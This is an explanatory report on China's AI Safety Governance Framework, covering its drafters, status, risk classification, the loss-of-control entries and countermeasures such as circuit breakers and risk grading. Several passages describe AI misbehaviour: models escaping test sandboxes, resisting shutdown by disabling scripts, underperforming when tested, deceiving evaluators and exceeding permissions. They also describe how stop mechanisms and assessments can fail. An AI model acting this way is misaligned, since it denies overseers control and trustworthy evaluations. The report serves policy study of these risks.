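# China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the ethics review system

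## The committee, the Party decisions and the status of the framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese policy document that sets out the risks of artificial intelligence and the measures that developers, service providers, users and regulators should take against them. It comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI standards. TC260 has released three versions, none of them binding: Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024, Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and Framework 3.0, the current text, on 14 September 2026.

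Two other areas of Chinese policy overlap with the framework. Ethics review, the older of the two, requires universities, institutes and companies to submit certain kinds of research to an ethics committee. The other is a system of AI safety supervision, which the Communist Party's Central Committee called for in July 2024. The framework's weight relative to these policies depends on who wrote it, what formal rank it has and whom it was written for.

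### TC260, the CAC and the drafters

TC260 answers to two authorities. The Standardization Administration, the state agency for standards, formed the committee, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). The committee takes policy direction from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media policy, says the committee's task is to work out with industry experts what top-level cybersecurity policy requires in practice. For example, after the CAC issued measures on generative AI in 2023, TC260 published standards for building a "clean" training dataset, meaning one without politically sensitive content.

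The drafting team has changed with each version. TC260 led the work on Framework 1.0 and collected views from across the AI community, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For Framework 2.0, the CAC gave the organising role to CNCERT/CC, the national emergency centre for computer security, which brought in AI institutions, research institutes and companies. The acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). TC260 took the organising role back for Framework 3.0. The release notice, in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), credits the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, along with unnamed institutes and companies. It does not mention CNCERT/CC, but the list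 is open-ended, so the centre may still have contributed.

These changes probably matter less than they seem to, because CNCERT/CC, the academy and the support centre are all under the CAC, which guided the work on both later versions. The CAC also had an interest in Framework 1.0, which Gao Lin, the director of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, praised as one of the government's "landmark achievements", according to MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024).

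Staff of the two bodies behind Framework 3.0 have since explained it in state media. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the support centre said that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of a model's guardrails. English-speaking specialists would class most of this as computer security, but it also counts as AI safety in Chinese, which uses one word for both safety and security.

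### Safety or security

In English, "safety" usually concerns harm that a system causes through accident or its own behaviour, while "security" concerns protection against attackers or threats to the state. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, so translators have to choose. The official English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) mostly uses "safety", but one heading reads "Safety and security risks", and the principles put equal emphasis on "development and security". State media used "security" instead. Xinhua's English report on the release had "security governance", and Qiu (2024), in *Governance framework promotes AI security*, wrote of AI security throughout. The English for the same Chinese phrase can even change within a page. Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a translation of the Party's study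 guide to its July 2024 programme, has "AI safety" in the title of a question and "AI security" in the answer.

Experts do not agree on the scope of the English term either. Writers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank in Washington, call AI safety a deeply contested concept worldwide and say translation adds to the difficulty. Readers of Chinese policy therefore cannot be sure from the word "safety" or "security" alone whether an official English text is meant to cover AI that escapes human control. TC260's list of risks in Framework 1.0 includes opaque models, foreign restrictions on chip exports, threats to "ideological security" and AI that tries to seize control from humans.

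### The Party's decisions on ethics and on AI safety

The Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission, or Reform Commission, is a top Party body chaired by Xi Jinping that approves major reforms before ministries carry them out. It has made two decisions that matter for research ethics. In July 2019 it approved the plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. In December 2021 it approved a set of "opinions", or policy instructions to the rest of the state, on strengthening ethics governance in science and technology. The Party and the government published the opinions in March 2022. Both decisions cover science as a whole, with AI as one field among several.

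The call for AI safety supervision came from higher up, from the Party's Central Committee. The Central Committee holds a handful of full meetings, or plenums, in each five-year term, and traditionally uses the third for large reforms. The Third Plenum of the current committee met from 15 to 18 July 2024 and adopted the CPC Central Committee's *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), which the Party published on 21 July. The official English title uses "resolution", but NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) uses "decision", the more usual translation of the Chinese *jueding*, and the document is commonly called the Third Plenum Decision.

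The Central Committee wrote that it would "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". A literal translation of the Chinese phrase (建立人工智能安全监管制度) is "establish an AI *anquan* supervision system". The commitment appears in Part XIII, on national security, under a heading about public security. The same sentence first promises a stronger cybersecurity system, and the passages before it cover disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biosafety and biosecurity. The Central Committee thus placed AI among hazards that the state already monitors through dedicated agencies. It did not say which agency should supervise AI or what developers would have to do.

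A different passage, in Part X on culture, deals with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or video. There the Central Committee promised to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". The neighbouring sentences are about online content, public opinion and the protection of minors on the internet, so the concern there is what AI systems publish. China Media Project combined the two passages in its account of the Decision and presented the supervision system as part of the work on generative AI. The text does not support this, because the passages are eleven numbered items apart and the one on safety is not limited to generative systems.

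*Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, by Bit Wise, counts four mentions of AI in all; the other two concern strategic industries and international cooperation. Research ethics appears separately, among the reforms to science. The Chinese text there (加强科技伦理治理) means "strengthen ethics governance in science and technology", the same wording as in the 2021 opinions, though the official English version promises only to see that "ethical standards are adhered to". The Party's programme thus lists ethics governance and AI safety supervision as separate tasks under separate headings.

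All the reform tasks in the Decision are due by the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic in 2029. According to NPC Observer, the Central Committee also named seven laws to pass or amend, none of which is an AI law. That leaves several ways to build the supervision system, including regulations, standards and new duties for existing agencies.

The study guide has the fullest official explanation of why the Party wants such a system. Its compilers, two publishing houses under the Party's propaganda and organisation departments, gave three reasons in the answer to question 97. The first is that AI is developing fast and may disturb employment, privacy, social ethics and international relations. The second is that high-quality growth requires China to avoid the old mistake of "development first, governance later". The third is that China wants to take part in and lead global AI governance.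 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a Beijing-based group that works on AI safety, drew attention to the second reason, a warning against sacrificing safety for development.

### Legal status

The framework is guidance. It is neither a law nor a national standard, although a standards committee, TC260, issued it. The CAC's notice for Framework 2.0 classes it as a "technical document" of the committee, and TC260 described the first version to *China Daily* as "essential technical guidance". Sheehan and Singer compare it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary for American companies.

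A Chinese company that disregards the framework therefore breaks no rule unless the same duty exists elsewhere, as it often does. In Framework 1.0, for example, TC260 tells developers to respect the rules on personal information, cross-border data and export control, which already bind them. Other items are impossible to enforce. China Media Project called Framework 1.0 a roadmap "or even a wishlist", citing its demand for AI whose reasoning people can explain and predict, which current methods cannot deliver, and its advice that the public read service agreements carefully before use.

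Documents like the framework, which are not national standards, can still become binding in practice. One example is the technical document TC260 published in February 2024 on how to assess the security of generative AI. Under measures from July 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators in China must register them with the government. Concordia AI explains that registration requires testing the model on a bank of questions about the risks in TC260's document, and that both provincial and national regulators must approve the result. The document has in effect become part of the requirements for entering the Chinese market. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had registered. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would with its counterpart.

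Geopolitechs observes that the CAC has been slow to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and argues that yearly updates to the framework maintain the agency's influence in the meantime. According to China Media Project, officials prefer to regulate AI through "small incisions", narrow standards and guidelines that they can revise quickly, because they think a single comprehensive law like the European Union's would be too rigid for the technology.

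### The Global AI Governance Initiative and the Third Plenum

In the opening paragraph of Framework 1.0, TC260 wrote that it had drawn up the text to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's position on AI that Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. The Initiative is a diplomatic document that calls for people-centred AI and for equality and mutual benefit between countries. Framework 1.0 does not mention the Third Plenum, though it appeared less than eight weeks afterwards and could be read as the first part of the supervision system.

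Later official accounts of the framework's origin do not mention the Plenum either. The CAC's notice for Framework 2.0 and Xinhua's text of the notice for 3.0 both trace the earlier work to the Initiative. In the Chinese preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee mentions neither the Initiative nor the Plenum, and justifies the new version by recent trends in AI and the challenges they bring. The Party's study guide cites the Initiative but not the framework, which is weak evidence either way because the framework was not yet public when the Plenum met.

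The closest thing to an official link between Framework 1.0 and the Third Plenum's decisions is an interview that the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, gave to Xinhua on 12 August 2024, four weeks before the framework's release. He explained how the agency would carry out the Plenum's decisions on cyberspace and, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, said that China would develop standards to hold the bottom line on AI safety. The framework fits that promise well, because TC260 would write many of those standards. China Media Project read Framework 1.0 as an early sign of what the Plenum's supervision system might look like.

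That reading is reasonable, but it remains an inference from timing and content. The timing is also evidence against it, because a committee that consulted widely across the AI community had probably started work before 18 July. A shared source, the Initiative, would explain the resemblance just as well. China Media Project notes that the idea of an AI safety supervision system first appeared in the Initiative, and the Party's study guide presents the Initiative as part of the background to the Plenum's call. TC260 could have been implementing the Initiative, as it said it was, and still have produced something that the CAC could use when the Party asked for supervision.

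### Domestic or international audience

The reference to a diplomatic initiative also raises doubt about whom the framework was written for, a question Sheehan and Singer take up in their analysis of Framework 2.0. If TC260 wrote mainly for foreigners, the passages on catastrophic risk could be meant to make China look responsible, and would reveal little about its plans. If it wrote mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, those passages are more likely to show what officials think and what standards will follow.

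There is real evidence that the framework was written with a foreign audience in mind. TC260 published an official English translation with each version and included calls for international cooperation, such as sharing information about new threats from AI. An official of CNCERT/CC presented Framework 2.0 as a step towards cross-border cooperation. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote a commentary on Framework 2.0, called that version a "China solution" for global governance.

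Sheehan and Singer nonetheless conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic. Their best evidence is that within four months of Framework 1.0, TC260 had a draft plan for the domestic standards needed to implement it. They also note that the CAC launched Framework 2.0 at its annual Cybersecurity Week, an event for the Chinese public, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting in New York a week later. China took a different proposal there, on cooperation in spreading the use of AI. In their view, the framework lets China lead by example abroad but does not prepare for any particular international agreement.

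The record of outcomes should count for more than the translations, which cost little and would be useful to foreign companies in China in any case. Framework 3.0 fits the same pattern. TC260 again released it at Cybersecurity Week with a full English text. Most of the explanation in CNR's report concerns the duties of Chinese government departments, companies and industry associations. The report covers the international role last, when Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes China's approach as a practical reference for global AI safety governance and stresses helping Global South countries build their own AI capacity.

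## How the framework classifies ethical risks and loss of control

TC260 sorts AI risks by where they come from. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a flawed model or poisoned training data. Application risks come from how people use or misuse AI. Derivative risks, which the committee added in 2025, are wider effects on society, ethics or the environment. The committee matches risks with countermeasures, so a risk's category affects which countermeasures apply to it.

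Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, has changed places twice.

| Version | Risk categories | Main place of ethical risks | Place of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Inherent, application | A group within application risks | One of three ethical risks |
| 2.0 (2025) | Inherent, application, derivative | Derivative risks | Derivative risks, and a new fifth principle |
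| 3.0 (2026) | Inherent, application, derivative | Derivative risks, with some entries under robots | All three categories, and the fifth principle |

### One of three ethical risks in Framework 1.0

In 2024 TC260 divided AI's application risks into four groups: cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical. Section 3.2.4 of the framework lists three ethical risks. The first is that people could use AI to profile others by behaviour, status and personality and then discriminate against whole groups, while an "intelligence divide" widens between regions. The second is that AI could disrupt the social order by changing industries and traditional views on employment, fertility and education. The third is that AI may become uncontrollable in the future.

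The committee describes a future in which an AI could acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt to seize control from humans. The official English version states that "there is a risk" of this. The Chinese is more cautious, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, translates it as a risk that "could not be ruled out". Developers can test whether a model copies itself, but there is no accepted test for self-awareness.

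The framework lists loss of control under ethical risks, which may seem odd to readers of English-language debates, where AI ethics usually means fairness, privacy and accountability. The placement probably arose because TC260 traced every risk either to technical flaws or to misuse, abuse and malicious use. Neither category fits power-seeking well, because an AI could seek power without anyone misusing it, and in 2024 the committee treated such behaviour as a future possibility rather than a defect of existing models. The ethical group was the closest fit because it already included the broadest social changes.

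The committee was willing to list the same problem twice, as it did with discrimination. It placed biased algorithms and datasets among the inherent risks, as a defect that engineers can reduce, and placed the social discrimination that AI may cause under ethics.

The English phrase "loss of control" appears in Framework 1.0 under real-world risks, where it refers to systems in fields such as transport or energy that fail because of improper use or an outside attack. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no agreed definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature. It distinguishes between a machine no longer operating by its rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to operate and manage it. The first can happen without the second, as when a delivery robot ignores its route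 but still has a working off switch.

### Derivative risks and the fifth principle in Framework 2.0

Framework 2.0 put AI's wider social effects in a separate category. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China, lists job losses, pressure on resources and energy, amplified bias, and threats to education and innovation. Jiang quotes further warnings about computing facilities' use of electricity, land and water, and about users becoming emotionally dependent on humanlike products. Sheehan and Singer point to research ethics in fields such as biology and genetics, where AI makes sensitive information easier to obtain.

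In 2024, TC260 mentioned employment only as one of the subjects on which AI might change traditional views. A year later, it wrote that the value of labour was weakening and that demand for traditional labour was falling markedly.

Some commentators overlook the change in structure. Geopolitechs attributes all three categories to Framework 1.0 and gives data centres' electricity use and students' loss of creativity as examples of its derivative risks. Neither example is in the 2024 text, where TC260 undertakes to identify risks "from two perspectives: the technology itself and its application". In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, dates the attention to derivative risks to Framework 2.0, as SESEC does.

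TC260 moved the passage on AI escaping control into the new category. According to Jiang, the passage appears there alongside warnings about work, resources, emotional dependence and the social order. TC260 kept the behaviours described in 2024 almost unchanged but added a possible trigger, sudden "leaps" in intelligence that exceed expectations. The framework therefore still grouped loss of control with ethical and social risks, but no longer classified it as a result of how people apply AI.

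Framework 2.0 also has an entry on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger is that extremists could misuse what a model learnt in training, or documents it can look up, to design and make such weapons. Framework 1.0 had a similar entry under the misuse of dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. Counting the phrase "loss of control" in Framework 2.0 would therefore overstate how much of the text concerns AI acting on its own.

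The new fifth principle is better evidence of a change in priorities. The four principles of Framework 1.0 covered balancing innovation and safety, responding quickly to new risks, combining technical and management measures, and cooperating internationally. The committee then added a fifth, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", in The Straits Times' translation. Loss of control is the only danger named in the five principles' titles, so preventing it is an aim of the whole framework as well as an item in its list of risks. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted by Jiang, called the result a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

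### A present defect in Framework 3.0

By September 2026, TC260 was describing part of the problem as already present. Section 2.1.1(d) lists model behaviour that departs from expectations among the inherent risks. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, underperformed on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of test environments into real outside systems. It concludes that such behaviour creates new difficulties in controlling and interrupting models and in trusting safety test results.

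TC260 thus now treats acquiring outside resources, one of the five behaviours from 2024, as a defect of current models rather than a speculation about the future. The new entry omits self-replication and self-awareness. In the introduction to the risk list, the committee still counts the more distant possibility that AI escapes human control among the derivative risks, after AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethical norms. (The English table of contents uses "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another for the same Chinese term.) TC260 now treats loss of control much as it treated discrimination in 2024, putting the technical cause in one category and the social consequence in another. This division is close to the two meanings in the Tsinghua glossary.

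Application risks have changed as well, because AI agents and robots now have headings of their own. Agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and TC260 gives them four entries:

- stolen identities and excessive permissions;
- faults in reasoning and planning, including misread intentions and hijacked goals;
- compromised tools and plug-ins;
- false, polluted or stolen memories.

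Much of this is conventional computer security, in which an outsider attacks the agent. The planning entry also covers how an agent can stray from its task through its own limitations. In a separate entry on cyberattacks, the committee describes an agent with a legitimate goal that oversteps its rules, forms the intention to attack and carries out the attack by itself.

For robots and other "embodied" AI, the entries cover perception, physical accidents, contact with people and group behaviour. One robot out of control in a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles could set off a chain of failures. Explaining the new headings to China's state broadcaster in CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen said that earlier information technology mostly projected the physical world into cyberspace, whereas what agents do in cyberspace now affects the physical world.

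Some ethical risks have become more concrete in the same way. TC260 lists several under contact between people and robots: emotional dependence and manipulation, violation of bodily boundaries, users mistaking a humanlike machine for something it is not, and a lack of ethical rules and clear liability. Framework 2.0 had presented emotional dependence as an effect on society, but TC260 now also treats it as a hazard of a particular kind of product, which a manufacturer can address.

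The broadest warning is in the preface, where the committee writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency. Models optimise their own learning and improve themselves recursively, so each improvement helps to produce the next. The committee says that whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance". In Framework 2.0, the trigger was a sudden future leap. The preface to 3.0 describes a process that has already begun, but leaves open where it leads.

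This concern had reached senior levels before TC260 included it in the framework. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, Concordia AI's account of the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that Zheng Nanning warned there of loss of control through recursive self-improvement. Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on AI that April. There is no evidence that his warning led to the preface's wording.

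### Existential risk and the control of content

Commentators disagree about how much these additions matter. Hong Yanqing considers the extreme risks one of the most important updates in Framework 2.0. In a commentary translated by Sheehan and Singer, he writes that the framework brought existential risks "into policy considerations", by which he means both the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

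Framework 3.0 gives his reading more support. In 2024 the first principle was to act promptly against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 version adds threats to human survival and development. In it, TC260 also calls for work on shared, or at least "consensus", international norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Framework 1.0 has no such passage.

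Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0 and think the Party would put politically sensitive content first. Such content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and employment as secondary concerns. They see the attention to weapons and loss of control as a real attempt to think ahead, but do not expect it to displace content control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) supports their account of the rules so far, noting that catastrophic risk entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents. It also cites the view of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, that control of information comes first in the government's unwritten ranking of risks.

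Not all Chinese experts rank extreme risks highly either. One major state-affiliated think tank accepts that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) could escape control. But according to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, it gives this a medium-to-low governance priority because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term.

The risk list in Framework 3.0 contains evidence that content is important, since even technical entries often concern what a model produces. TC260 warns that malicious instructions can get a model past its guardrails to produce illegal information, which in China includes banned political speech, and that unsuitable training data can have the same result. Derivative risks take up only about two of the eleven pages of the Chinese list. Page counts are a crude measure, especially now that some of the material on control appears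 elsewhere, but they do not suggest that the document is organised around catastrophic risks.

TC260's framework has no separate category for catastrophic risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares several classifications, proposes a group of "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" that would include both AI beyond effective human control and easier access to dangerous capabilities. TC260 sorts risks by source, so it separates dangers that a classification by severity would group together. This makes extreme risks harder to find in the framework, but it does not prove that officials take them lightly.

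Hong's claim is compatible with Sheehan and Singer's forecast of what the state will enforce first, because he is describing what policymakers have begun to discuss. Sheehan and Singer also observe that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control, so a government preoccupied with political control has its own reason to worry about losing control of AI.

Events since their October 2025 article suggest that loss of control has become a more prominent concern. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave final decisions to users, according to The Straits Times. In July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that the authorities should watch both intrinsic and derivative risks, and that AI should "always remain under human control". His two kinds of risk match categories that TC260 was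 already using. The fifth principle in Framework 3.0 ends with the same demand for human control, perhaps echoing the speech. The May guidelines, though, cover agents already on the market, and officials could enforce them strictly without having a view on whether AI might one day seize power.

### Responses to the extinction warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, warned that increasingly powerful AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Framework 3.0 came out during the resulting debate, but a text of that length, with many contributing institutions, was almost certainly well advanced by then, so its passages on control are better read as a continuation of the two earlier versions. China's AI regulator had also already flagged loss of control and biological risks from AI, according to the headline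 of Concordia AI's 10 September briefing.

Chinese officials and state media responded mainly by discussing whose AI was dangerous and who should govern it. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for AI security to be strengthened comprehensively. According to a report in The Straits Times, the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, had attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. That criticism concerned the rivalry between the two countries more than the accuracy of the warnings.

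Beijing's diplomatic answer was more conciliatory. Beijing called for stronger global governance led by the United Nations and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone (Free Press Journal, *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework*, 2026). This fits China's long-standing position and also denies American companies the right to set the terms of a slowdown.

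CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) contrasts, in general terms, the American debate about whether frontier AI could threaten humanity with the view, largely held by Chinese policymakers, that AI is a powerful technology they can govern. This fits the tone and most of the entries of Framework 3.0, which are written on the assumption that a classified risk has a remedy. It fits the preface less well, because TC260 leaves open there whether people will be able to keep up with AI that improves itself.

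Chen's emphasis on American models also leaves out part of the problem. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. TC260 was more even-handed than the minister. Its entry on unexpected behaviour names no company or country and treats the defect as one that any sufficiently autonomous model may have.

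## Countermeasures, risk grades and the standards built on them

In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 describes a method that all three versions share, which is to classify the risks, respond with technology, and then add wider governance. Technical countermeasures are changes that engineers make to a model, its data or the equipment around it. Governance measures include rules, training and cooperation by ministries, industry associations and companies. The method works only if the countermeasures match the risks, and at first the countermeasures for loss of control matched that risk only loosely.

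### The risk table in Framework 1.0

TC260 ended Framework 1.0 with a table that matches 26 risks with 21 technical countermeasures and ten governance measures. The table lists five technical countermeasures for improper or poisoned training data, including strictly excluding data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It lists only one for uncontrollable AI, 4.2.4(b), which is that AI systems in key sectors should have efficient emergency management and control measures. These sectors include government departments, critical information infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety or health.

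This measure depends on where a system is used, regardless of its capabilities. A power company would need emergency controls for its AI, but a laboratory whose experimental model had begun to copy itself would need them only if it worked for a key sector, even though TC260's description of the risk fits the laboratory better. The committee also lists 4.2.4(b) as a countermeasure to AI's challenge to the traditional social order. That risk includes changing views on fertility and education, which emergency controls seem unlikely to affect.

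The governance column is even less specific. All 13 application risks share the same five measures: graded management of AI uses, traceability, training for specialists, public education and supervision, and international cooperation. TC260 also proposed research into how AI decisions can be corrected, and an emergency response system with plans and drills. Both would help against an AI that stopped obeying people, but the table lists them only beside inherent risks such as opaque models and software backdoors.

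At least one pairing of risk and countermeasure looks like a mistake. The only technical countermeasure listed for AI failures in transport, energy and medicine is to trace the end use of AI systems to prevent their use in making weapons of mass destruction. The measure next to it, which limits a system to a preset scope of service, would fit better.

TC260 put more practical advice on human control outside the table, in its guidelines for developers, service providers and users. Users in key sectors should keep AI under human authorisation, record when people reject its decisions, and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. Developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. The table therefore understates the committee's 2024 advice on control, though all of this advice assumes that people can still switch the system off.

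### Registration above an unspecified threshold

As a governance measure, TC260 proposed in section 5.1 that China register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach "a certain threshold", as well as systems in specific industries. Registered systems would need safety protection throughout their life cycle, from design to maintenance.

TC260 gave no figure or unit for the threshold. The phrase could refer to the computation used to train a model, the hardware it runs on or its results on reasoning tests, and each reading would cover different systems. For example, a small, recent model might reason better than a large, older one trained with far more computation. TC260 also did not name an agency to keep the register.

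China's existing registration system, by contrast, covers chatbots and image generators because they serve the public, regardless of their capability. China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) puts the number of registered generative models at more than 700 by the end of 2025, over twice the total a year earlier. A company that kept a powerful model for its own research could stay outside this system. A threshold based on capability would cover such a model, which matters for loss of control because a model can misbehave in a laboratory before any customer uses it.

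### Emergency stops, human authority and assessment

Framework 2.0 addressed loss of control more directly. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 suggested "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". In engineering, a circuit breaker trips automatically when a reading passes a set limit, so it works even when nobody is watching. One-click control, as the name suggests, lets a person stop the system with a single command, including in response to dangers the designers did not foresee.

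Neither is much use if the AI can tamper with it. According to the reports that TC260 cites in Framework 3.0, some of the models that resisted shutdown did so by altering or disabling the shutdown script. A stop command offers little protection if it is stored among files the agent has permission to edit. It is safer to cut off the agent's network access, passwords or power from outside, as long as the agent has not already copied itself elsewhere.

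TC260 also added an appendix on trustworthy AI that lists human control first. Developers should build a control system into the critical stages of an AI system so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". How much authority people have in practice depends on their working conditions. A nurse who has two seconds to approve each of several hundred recommendations has the final decision only formally. The 2024 advice to record rejected decisions offers a partial check, because hospital staff who never overrule the system may have stopped examining its suggestions.

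Sheehan and Singer highlight the call for "an AI safety assessment system". They think the science of measuring AI risks is immature everywhere and that China is behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks. In a state broadcaster report republished by CNR, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that under Framework 3.0, companies assess their own systems, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and carry out spot checks. The tests change as the technology does. All three layers are vulnerable to models that recognise a test and hide what they can do.

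The organization of the guidelines also changed. In 2024 TC260 wrote separate lists for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. Framework 2.0 arranged the advice by life-cycle stage instead, according to SESEC, which expects this to leave fewer gaps. Framework 3.0 has four stages: researching and developing models, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them. The newer arrangement suits a hospital that adapts a model, runs it and relies on its answers, because such a hospital would have fallen under three of the 2024 lists, but the older one made it easier to see who was responsible for what.

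### How risk grading works

Framework 1.0 contained the idea of grading AI systems but no method. TC260 supplied the outline of one in 2025. An assessor would work roughly as follows:

1. Consider the application scenario, meaning what the AI is for and what harm a failure could do there.
2. Consider the level of intelligence, meaning how capable the system is and how much it does without a person.
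3. Consider the scale, meaning how many people or organisations depend on it.
4. Place the risk at one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious.
5. Choose safety measures to match the level.

The texts leave unclear how the three factors combine into a single level. TC260 repeats the factors in the second principle of Framework 3.0, where the Chinese wording leaves room for others, but gives no formula there. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer mention one in their accounts of Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer call the system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it.

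An invented example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a clinic uses an AI triage assistant to read patients' descriptions of their symptoms and suggest how urgently each person needs a doctor, and a nurse makes the decision. If the clinic sees 50 patients a day and the assistant underrates one case in a thousand, it makes a dangerous suggestion about once every 20 days, and the nurse has a chance to catch it. An assessor might reasonably call the risk moderate, because the scenario is serious but the system has little autonomy and a small reach.

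The provincial health authority then gives the assistant to every hospital, and nurses still make the decisions. With 100,000 patients a day, the same error rate produces 100 dangerous suggestions daily. Only the scale has changed, so an assessor who goes by the most worrying factor would now raise the level sharply, while one who averages the three factors would raise it less. Two regulators could therefore follow the framework in good faith and grade the same product differently.

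Finally, the authority lets the assistant book appointments and dispatch ambulances without anyone checking its decisions first. One faulty update could misdirect patients in every hospital. An assessor would have good reason to choose "major" or even "extremely serious", although the model is no less accurate than it was in the clinic. The province would then need an automatic breaker, a person with authority over doubtful cases and enough trained staff to return to manual triage.

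### Sandboxes and agents in Framework 3.0

Before that last step, the province could try the assistant in a single city. This is the idea behind a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets a company test a new product under supervision and within limits. In the first principle of Framework 3.0, TC260 encourages sandboxes and similar mechanisms to give new technology room to make and correct mistakes, but adds that developers and regulators must maintain a minimum level of safety. In a separate section on governance, it calls for a sandbox mechanism that is "flexible, dynamic, and controllable".

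"Sandbox" also has a technical meaning, an isolated computing environment for testing software, and in 2024 TC260 had already advised developers to test models in simulations of this kind. A sound regulatory sandbox for agents depends on secure technical isolation, because a regulator can tolerate mistakes in a trial only if the damage stays inside it, and some models have already escaped their test environments.

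Agents have their own appendix, "Agentic AI risk management framework". It runs to nine pages in Chinese, compared with about six for all the technical countermeasures in the main text, which gives some idea of TC260's priorities. In the main text, the committee explains that an agent's faulty reasoning can turn into real operations when the agent has permission to use networks, run programs and handle files, but limits on its behaviour, technical isolation and real-time monitoring are too weak. This suggests that the triage assistant should be allowed to book an appointment but not to alter a medical record, and that any attempt to alter one should trigger an alarm.

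In the fifth principle, TC260 names agents that get out of control as a prominent risk and calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. More detailed work on agents had begun before the framework appeared. On 29 July 2026 the committee opened a two-week consultation on security requirements for interaction between agents and other parties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*, an entry in a database of digital regulation.

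### From guidance to standards

Standards turn such advice into requirements that a company can test itself against. After Framework 1.0 came out, SESEC expected new Chinese standards to largely follow the framework's elements, and much of TC260's later work has done so.

| Document | Status | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), January 2025 | Draft plan for future standards | No |
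| Labelling method for AI-generated content, 2025 | In force since September 2025 | Yes |
| Basic safety requirements for generative AI services, April 2025 | In force since November 2025 | No, recommended |
| Classification and grading of AI application security, July 2026 | Draft for comment | No |

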